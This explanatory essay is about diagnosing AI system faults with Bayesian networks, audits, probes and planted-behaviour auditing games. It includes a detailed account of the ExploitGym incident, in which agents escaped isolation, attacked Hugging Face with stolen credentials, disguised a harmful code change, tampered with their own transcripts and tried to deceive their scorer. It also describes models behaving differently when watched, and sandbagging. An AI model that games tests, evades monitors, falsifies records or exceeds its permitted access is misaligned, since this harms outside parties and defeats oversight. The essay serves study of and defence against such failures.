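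Audits can share errors, just as monitors can. If seven audits each catch 30% of hidden aims and all find nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden aim would fall to 1.3% if the audits were independent, but would be 7.6% if they all missed the same models.

### Faults that respond to being watched

The networks described so far give each link a fixed strength. This is reasonable for a broken tool, which fails just as often whether or not an engineer is watching. But a model can behave differently when its situation looks like a test, so the chance that a hidden aim produces a visible symptom depends on how the model is observed.

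Suppose an audit catches 90% of hidden aims when the model doesn't recognise the audit and 10% when it does. If models recognise three audits in four, the overall catch rate is 30%. But if engineers calibrate the audit on models with planted misbehaviour that occurs whether or not they are being watched, they will measure a catch rate of 90%. They will then report a 1.2% risk of a hidden aim after a clean result, when the correct figure is 7.6%.

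A Bayesian network can represent this with an extra operating condition, "the situation looks like a test", and a separate link strength for each case. The strength for unwatched runs is hard to estimate, because measuring it means watching them.

Replays have the same weakness. In the earlier example, 40 replays made it almost certain that the agent was pursuing the score. Suppose instead that an agent with a hidden aim behaves exactly like a score-seeking agent in every replay. The same results then leave a 17% probability that the agent has a hidden aim and an 83% probability that it is pursuing the score. Further replays of the same kind won't change those figures, because the two explanations form an ambiguity group.

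One reply is to calculate a range. If the audit's catch rate could be anything from zero to 90%, the probability of a concealed aim after a clean result is between 1.2% and 10.5%. The upper figure exceeds the 10% prior because a perfectly concealed aim always passes, while 5% of sound models fail. If the prior is also uncertain, say between 5% and 20%, the range widens to between 0.6% and 21%. An operator who would withdraw the model only above 25% can therefore keep it in service, but one with a threshold of 5% has learned too little to decide.

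Evidence that the system can't shape is more useful, when it exists. Examples are logs that a separate computer writes, records that another company holds, and effects that outsiders notice. How strongly this evidence is linked to a particular fault doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. However, such evidence shows what the system did and may not show its motive.

### Can evidence from inside a model carry the charge?

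If two aims lead to the same behaviour in every test, investigators have to look inside the model to tell them apart. They can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on this evidence.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely on its own to persuade people to take costly action. Suppose a well-tested method indicates that a model's proposed action would have terrible consequences and is probably deliberate, but no human can see how the harm would happen, even after an explanation. The essay argues that a company would be unlikely to withdraw a valuable model on that basis, and that the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many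 people can understand.

According to the essay, internal evidence is still useful in several ways. A probe can lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly bad, although a long enough search might make any model look bad. A probe can also support one interpretation of an ambiguous act, or lead staff to tighten their precautions. Internal reasoning that looks malicious and also predicts what the model does could be enough to support a serious accusation.

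One reason to rely more on internals is that a capable model might never misbehave where anyone can see it, or might do harm too subtle for people to follow. The essay acknowledges, as a drawback of its position, that such a model could act badly without leaving any convincing evidence. One reader took the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings well enough that a suspicious probe result would alarm the right people.

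Nobody knows a probe's error rates on real hidden aims, and better explanations would not fix this problem. Suppose the weak audit came back clean, leaving a 7.6% probability of a hidden aim, and a probe whose errors are independent of the audit's then raises an alarm. A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that probability to 45%, but a ratio of 2 would raise it to only 14%. Either figure could justify closer supervision, which takes little effort, but a public accusation requires a measured ratio.

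Training can also make a probe unreliable. The essay suggests that developers could use a robust detector to test ways of removing misalignment, or even train against the detector itself. A reader objected that this might only produce misalignment that the detector misses. Once developers have used a probe in this way, its readings are no longer beyond the system's influence.

### The Hugging Face incident as a diagnosis

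In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both dated August 26, try to explain why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

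#### The records

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check the transcripts for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the step where an agent wrote each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Some transcripts lost material when an agent's computing environment reset, and these gaps may not be random, because some agents tried to cause resets to erase their own records. The investigators saw no sign that this worked. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false results that agents had planted in the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their scan missed some tampering they knew about from other evidence.

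Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had powered the rest. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately.

The evidence about who was responsible is much firmer, because some of it came from outside OpenAI's systems. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had independently found the name of an OpenAI server.

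OpenAI had also seen symptoms more than three weeks before it recognised how serious the behaviour was. On June 27 a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

#### Inability and misread instructions

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed.

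Impossible tasks are best treated as an operating condition. They explain why agents looked for another route, but an agent that can't finish a task could report that instead. Agents had done something similar in May, during training on unrelated tasks. When they couldn't reach files they needed, they probed the same internal service and left notes there for other agents, so the behaviour was not limited to a hacking test.

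The transcripts count against the explanation that the agents misread their task, which seemed plausible at first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. But the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, although they based this on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. They say agents may still have taken requests on the message board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

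OpenAI's closest equivalent to a replay changed the instructions and the surrounding software at the same time, switching to the system prompt and software that its customers use. The tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could then fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not name the model tested. The drop shows that the conduct depends heavily on the setting. But a score-seeking agent may also obey a firmer prompt, so we can't conclude that the original agents had misunderstood.

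#### Pursuit of the score

The investigators had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. One agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
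| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or earlier records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked, though they add that they had no time to check the labels closely. OpenAI's report emphasises agents looking for solutions, but either way the agents were trying to get a passing score.

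The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They had already worked out which answers it would accept, and OpenAI had not switched on any transcript check. Telling the agents this in a replay would be a good test, because agents aiming only for a high score should then submit the answer and stop. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run a replay on the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

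Further evidence comes from OpenAI's training records, which show that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common over the training runs that led to the model, and that some of this behaviour had been rewarded.

Pursuit of the score doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances in order to get results that would help others. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their own scores, but at least one still had a large budget left and gave it up under pressure from its peers. OpenAI suspects that training in teamwork had carried over to agents with unrelated tasks. A network for this incident would need a node for a tendency to help others, which the four explanations at the start leave out.

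#### A hidden aim

Scans of the transcripts found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. OpenAI reports the same pattern and says the agents were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. This is some evidence against a concealed plan, but we don't know what share of such reasoning the audit would catch, and one of the models involved carried out most of it. The agents also showed little loyalty to their overseers. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

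The agreed scope excluded the questions that would test for a lasting aim, including whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover both questions and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

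The most probable explanation is therefore pursuit of the score, made worse by impossible tasks and encouragement from other agents. The evidence for it is strong enough to justify changing the training and the tests. There is little evidence of a hidden aim, but nobody has tested for one properly.

The agreement between the reports adds limited confidence because both depend on OpenAI's data, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its own report. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

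#### Was it intentional?

Whether the attack was intentional depends on what "intentional" means. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they chose it as a means to an end. There is little sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. One of its employees told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". We do not know whether the agents would pursue the same ends in another setting.

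They also differed from one another. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

Reviewers can disagree about even a single act. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. A Sol reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues considered the act plainly malicious and deceptive.

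A reviewer who has to choose between "intentional" and "accidental" must answer several questions with one label. Separate labels would be more reliable: whether the agent recognised the limit, whether it broke the limit on purpose, whom it tried to deceive, if anyone, and whether it still breaks the limit when doing so no longer affects its score. The reviewer can often determine the first three from a transcript, but the last requires a replay.

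## How to check that a diagnosis is right

A diagnosis is easy to check when someone knows the real fault, but in a deployed system usually nobody does. Even after six days on OpenAI's premises, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could name only the most probable explanation.

Having people read the records is only a partial check on a diagnosis, because when a diagnostic method disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators study 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Each annotator sorted the failures into four broad categories and marked the earliest step where a correction could have helped. All three marked the same step in 74% of the runs. A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and made the final decisions. In 21% of the runs, the final categories differed from those the first three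 had proposed between them.

Researchers prefer cases in which they control the cause of the fault. They break a working system on purpose, train a model to misbehave, or fix the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away.

### Faults that engineers inject

A diagnostic competition in 2009 used ADAPT, an electrical power system at NASA's Ames Research Center that resembles those on spacecraft. The organisers injected faults such as a stuck sensor or a failed fan, so they knew what was wrong and when it had begun. The winner was ProDiagnose, a program built around a Bayesian network with 601 variables for the full system. Ricks and Mengshoel, in *The Diagnostic Challenge Competition*, claim an accuracy of over 96% and a mean diagnostic time of less than a second. Their detailed results are more modest:

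| | Part of the system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 62, with at most one fault | 120, with up to three faults |
| Detection accuracy | 96.8% | 88.3% |
| Identification errors | 2 | 76 |
| Mean time to detect a fault | 1.4 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Mean time to identify it | 4.1 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

The 96% is for the easier test and measures only whether the program detected that something was wrong. *Methods for Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis*, a companion paper by Ricks and Mengshoel, gives the example of a program that mistakes a stuck voltage sensor for a failed inverter. The program gets full credit for detection and two identification errors, one for missing the sensor and one for wrongly reporting the inverter. Programs can rank differently on detection and identification. On the full system, the program RODON came fifth of six at detection but second at identification.

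When engineers inject a fault, they know the correct diagnosis, but natural faults may behave differently. The companion paper focuses on faults that start suddenly, persist and arise independently, though it notes that faults can also develop slowly, come and go, share a cause or trigger other faults. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it overlapped with two unrelated changes. Testing a diagnostic method by deleting an agent's memory at a random step would not have reproduced those conditions.

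Operators can check how closely an injected fault resembles the natural one once they have some confirmed natural cases. In the earlier example, deleting half the requirements made the hidden checks fail in 18 of 30 runs. Suppose engineers later confirm 20 natural cases of lost task state, and the checks failed in only five of them. The gap between 60% and 25% is too large to be explained by chance, so the injected fault is probably cruder than the natural one and the link strength is too high. The real rate may be lower than 25%, because engineers are more likely to confirm a fault that has caused visible trouble.

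### Misbehaviour that researchers plant

The equivalent of fault injection for hidden misbehaviour is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden aim or habit and ask auditors to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran such a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated investigator solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas.

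Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an automated investigator and the single model with 56. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that works only for the test cases. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour.
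- They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour.

They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combined with the two ways of planting, this gives four versions of each behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an investigator that could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

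Tools that examine the model's internals did less well. Some helped with particular models, but one that steers a model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. For the model that writes code to fit the test cases, one internal tool picked out activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the model's habit.

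The results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so much of the success must come from traces of the training. The best tool did particularly well on models trained on documents, as one would expect if those models continue plain text with pieces of what they had read. If a hidden aim emerged during ordinary training, there would be no such documents to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind may make their models easier to audit than models whose misbehaviour developed more diffusely.

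Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator has to make ten guesses whatever it finds. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an audit wrongly flags a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) includes harmless models, so auditors who suspect everything lose points. It also confirms that each planted fault is real. A sandbagging model, meaning one that performs below its ability, has to do at least ten percentage points better on some task when it receives a secret password, which shows that it still has the ability.

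Anthropic has since tested a light version of its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's internal work and two harmless ones. The sabotaging models made no special effort to avoid detection, so the test covers only basic cases. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false-accusation rate, because an auditor who cleared both could still have a rate as high as about 78% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound).

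### Repair as a test

Investigators don't have a known cause to check a diagnosis against when a failure occurs naturally, but they can test the diagnosis by correcting the cause it names. If the diagnosis is right, the failure should go away. With AI agents, the failure may also go away by itself, because a language model can respond differently on every run. To support the diagnosis, the correction therefore has to succeed more often than a re-run without it.

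Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, all running the same DeepSeek model, and collected 536 failures, which their annotators studied. Their program, SymTrace, records every model reply and tool result. To test a repair, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded replies up to a chosen step, so that everything before the repair is the same as in the failed run. The agents then continue live with the repair in place.

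They first checked how often a failure recurs when nothing is repaired. A complete re-run reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and a replay up to the faulty step reproduced it 81% of the time. Replay can't control what happens after that step. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but refused the replayed one. In 71% of the failures, replay also held little fixed because it reused only two or three recorded steps. When it could reuse at least nine, its advantage over a re-run grew to 26 percentage points.

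They then compared six ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Re-run with advice from a separate critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Re-run after the system reflects on its answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Plain re-run | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with an instruction that fits the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

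One attempt at correcting the suspected problem worked almost three times as often as three plain re-runs. Reflection and criticism did no better than re-running. This is good evidence that the symptoms contain useful information about where to intervene, although four out of five failures remained after the correction.

The experiment can't show whether the named cause was right, because Luan and colleagues tested the best method's chosen step and instruction only together. An instruction to resolve an unfinished problem might help at many steps. Giving the wrong instruction at the suspicious step, or the right one at a random step, would show how much the step and the instruction each contribute. A repair can also fail because the instruction was poor, even if the diagnosis was correct.

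An accepted answer doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system never found the weather records. When re-run without changes, it correctly answered 30%, but reported that it had relied on general historical patterns.

A run can also succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. More than half of the repeats failed (85 of 162), and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. The systems evidently complete some tasks only about half the time, while most of the 536 failures are on tasks they hardly ever complete. Engineers therefore need to know how often a particular failure disappears without a fix, because the average over all failures can be misleading.

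By Bayes' rule, a successful repair is weaker evidence for a diagnosis when the failure often vanishes without one. Suppose that correcting the true cause makes a failure vanish 80% of the time, and that correcting a wrong one leaves it as likely to vanish as in a plain re-run. If the failure vanishes in 5% of plain re-runs, a single success after the repair gives a likelihood ratio of 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05) in favour of the diagnosis. If it vanishes in half of them, the ratio is only 1.6, and even eight successes in ten repaired runs give a ratio of only about 7.

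Engineers can strengthen the check by reintroducing the suspected fault after fixing it. If the coding agent's visible and hidden test results agree when engineers roll back the test runner, and disagree again when they restore the new version, few other explanations remain. The repair also has to be specific to one fault. Telling an agent to reread the request before finishing could help both an agent that has lost half the requirements and one that is gaming the tests, so an improvement would not show which fault was present.

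### Measures of a good diagnosis

Accuracy, the most obvious score to compute once there are labelled cases, is often the least useful. Suppose gaming is present in 40 of 1,000 labelled runs of the coding agent. The network diagnoses gaming in 50 runs and is right in 30 of them. With 20 false alarms and 10 misses, its accuracy is 97%, but a program that never reported gaming would score 96%.

Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real faults that the network finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

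F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67

These figures should be calculated separately for each fault, because a network can have a good average and still never detect the rarest and most serious fault.

Several faults can be present at once, so it also helps to count how many faults the diagnosis gets wrong in each case. If the true faults are a changed tool interface and gaming, and the network's diagnosis is only lost task state, it has missed two faults and wrongly included one, which makes three mistakes. The best method in the Apollo experiments made about 1.1 such mistakes per case, out of 16 possible faults.

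None of these measures tests the probabilities. A network is well calibrated if faults it gives a 65% probability are present about 65% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the fault is present, 0 if it is absent), so lower scores are better.

The copied transcript monitor from an earlier example shows what these measures add. After a failed hidden check and a flag from both monitors, the correct probability of gaming was 65%, but a network that treated the copy as independent gave 85%. Over many such runs, the Brier scores are

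- correct network: 0.65 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.228
- overconfident network: 0.65 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.35 × 0.85² = 0.268

If we diagnose a fault whenever a network gives it a probability above 50%, we diagnose gaming in all these runs with either network, so the two have identical precision and recall. Only the Brier score and a calibration check reveal the mistake, which could matter a lot to an operator who would withdraw the model when the probability of gaming reaches 80%.

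Calibration isn't enough by itself. A network that ignored all evidence and gave gaming a 2% probability on every run would be perfectly calibrated if 2% of runs involve gaming. Its Brier score would be about 0.02, which is low because the fault is rare. A useful network has to score lower than that. Checking calibration also takes a fair number of labelled runs. Confirming a stated 65% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 runs that received roughly that probability.

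### Healthy cases and unfamiliar faults

All these scores depend on which cases are in the test set. TypoNet (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026, *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*), a tool for diagnosing computer networks, shows why the set should include systems with nothing wrong. In TypoNet, a language model translates a network's records into logical rules and discards any rule that the evidence contradicts. A conventional solver then reasons from the remaining rules. TypoNet injects faults into an emulated network to learn which faults cause which symptoms. AI agents can query the result when they investigate an incident.

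Hè and Apostolaki tested models on 96 incidents and 40 healthy networks. The two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, were reasonably good at finding faults without help, and GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.67 for naming the faulty devices. But the unaided agents also reported a fault in almost every healthy network. A test set made up only of incidents would not have revealed these false alarms, because every network in it would have had a real fault.

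With TypoNet, false alarms fell by a factor of two to three. If the unaided rate was close to 100%, the agents still flagged between a third and a half of the healthy networks, which would be hard to work with in practice. Suppose an agent detects 90% of incidents and flags 40% of healthy networks. About 84% of its alarms would be real on this test set, but only about 2% would be real if 1% of the networks it checked had a fault.

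Healthy test cases should include periods when a working system gives unusual readings, as well as quiet periods. ProDiagnose normally waits before giving its first diagnosis, because switching on ADAPT's power produces readings that look like faults. Ricks and Mengshoel measured a false-positive rate of 49% with ProDiagnose's other delays switched off, and 100% when they also removed the initial wait. For a coding agent, the hour after an update would be a similar test.

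Hè and Apostolaki also tested TypoNet on types of fault and regions of the network that it had not learned from, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. TypoNet raised GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.76, and from 0.59 to 0.82 on incidents whose symptoms appeared far from the cause. When they shuffled the rules at random, the score fell to 0.55, so the improvement depends on what the rules contain. The evaluation is preliminary and took place on an emulated network.

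When a fault is unfamiliar, a Bayesian network should assign a high probability to "unknown fault" or "none of these", and a test should give credit for that. Otherwise the test rewards a network for assigning a high probability to the nearest listed fault.

The same caution applies to results on cases that the builders have already seen. After the 2009 competition, Ricks and Mengshoel improved their network and tried it again on the same 120 scenarios. Detection accuracy rose from 88.3% to 99.2%. Some of the changes fixed real defects, such as a poor model of light bulbs, but the builders knew which scenarios had gone wrong, so the new figure is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new scenarios. AuditBench has a smaller problem of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. They illustrate the value of one internal tool with one of those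 12, a model that opposes AI regulation, where the tool raised the success rate from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

### How many labelled cases are enough

Antonante and colleagues give a formula for how far a measured error rate can be trusted. It applies to the average number of misidentified faults per case. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ measured average + N × √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × number of cases))

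Here N is the number of possible faults and ln is the natural logarithm. With 16 faults, 1,000 labelled cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is

16 × √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000) = 16 × 0.043 = 0.69

A method that made 1.0 mistakes per case in the test could therefore average up to 1.69 in use, a margin of 0.69. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 47,000 cases. For the 165 cases in the Apollo comparison, the margin is about 1.7, which is larger than the number of mistakes the best method made per case.

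The formula requires so many cases because it allows for the worst case, in which a method could make anywhere from 0 to 16 mistakes on each case. Most methods vary less than that. If the number of mistakes per case has a standard deviation of 1.2, the usual statistical estimate requires only about 550 cases for a margin of 0.1. That estimate is less reliable if the method occasionally makes many mistakes on a case.

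The formula also covers only the average number of mistakes per diagnosis. Antonante and colleagues use it to derive a guarantee about single diagnoses, but the guarantee doesn't follow. Suppose a method makes no mistakes in half of its diagnoses and two in each of the others, for an average of one. With enough data, the derived formula would imply that nearly every diagnosis contains at most 1.5 mistakes, when only half of them do.

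Both the bound and the usual estimate assume that the cases are independent and come from the same mix of faults and test results that the method will meet later. The Apollo cases came from ten simulated drives, with readings a fraction of a second apart, so many were near-duplicates. The bound and the estimate also assume that engineers settled on the method before using the cases to score it.

The assumption of an unchanging mix does not hold for a deployed AI system, even when engineers collect the data carefully. A new model version changes the link strengths, new users bring different tasks, and every successful repair makes one fault rarer. At 100 labelled cases a week, collecting 47,000 would take nine years, and the operator would have replaced the model many times by then. It makes more sense to rerun a fixed set of injected faults and healthy cases after each major change and keep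 each version's scores separate.

### Which numbers could reverse the diagnosis

Testing shows how often a network is right overall. For a single diagnosis, sensitivity analysis identifies which of the network's probabilities would change the answer if they were wrong.

In an example from ProDiagnose, the reading from a fan's speed sensor drops to "low", so either the sensor is wrong or the fan has slowed down. The network gives a 62% probability that the sensor is reading too low and a 37% probability that the fan is running too slowly. This assumes that 4% of such sensors have this fault. If the true figure were below about 2.5%, the fan would be the more likely cause. An engineer who doesn't know whether the fault rate is closer to 4% or 2% should inspect both the sensor and the fan.

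The same analysis works for the coding agent when all three alarms go off and there has been no update. The network gives lost task state (S) 69% and gaming (G) 32%. In the earlier table of a million runs, 1,606 of the runs with all three alarms have S without G, and 640 have G without S. Runs with both faults don't affect the ranking. An error therefore reverses it if it changes the ratio between those two numbers by a factor of 2.5. Changing one probability at a time gives these limits:

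| Probability | Value used | G overtakes S if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of S | 5% | below 2.1% |
| Prior of G | 2% | above 4.9% |
| Link from S to failed hidden checks | 0.4 | below 0.14 |
| Link from S to the transcript monitor | 0.2 | below 0.06 |
| Link from S to tool errors | 0.3 | below 0.07 |
| Leak for tool errors | 0.05 | above 0.21 |
| Link from G to failed hidden checks | 0.8 | (no value is enough) |
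| Link from G to the transcript monitor | 0.6 | (no value is enough) |

A changed tool interface (T) would become the most probable fault if its prior rose from 2% to above about 9%, as it does after an update.

Engineers can use the table to decide which numbers to check further. Measuring gaming's link strengths more accurately wouldn't change this diagnosis, because S would still come first even if gaming always set off both the hidden checks and the transcript monitor. The leak for tool errors is worth checking, since restarting services after an update could easily push it above 21%.

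Small errors can combine, but the priors matter most and are the hardest numbers to obtain. The three alarms together hardly distinguish S from G, so S comes first only because its prior is two and a half times G's. If the two faults were equally common, G would come out slightly ahead.

A change in the priors can alter the ranking of faults without altering the operator's decision. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the response to gaming takes little effort and is worthwhile whenever the probability of gaming is above 15%. The prior of G would have to fall from 2% to below about 0.75% before the response stopped being worthwhile, so the operator can start on it before the diagnosis is settled. To find out which fault is more likely, engineers would do better to read the memory logs than to refine the priors.
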